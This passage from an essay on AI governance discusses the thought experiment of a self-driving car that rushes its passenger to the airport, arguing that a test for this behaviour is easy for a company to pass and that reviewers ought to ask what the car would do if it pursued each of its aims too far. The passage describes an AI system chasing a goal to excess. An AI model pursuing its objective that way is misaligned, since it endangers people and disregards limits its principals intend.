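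The story of the car that rushes its passenger to the airport avoids these problems. Almost everyone agrees that the car behaves badly, and an engineer can write a test for that behavior. But the story has a weakness as an argument for governance, because a company can pass the test too easily by giving passengers no way to ask for speed. Design reviewers would have to look beyond the passenger's request, list every aim the software pursues, such as not blocking other vehicles, and ask what the car would do if it pursued each one too far.
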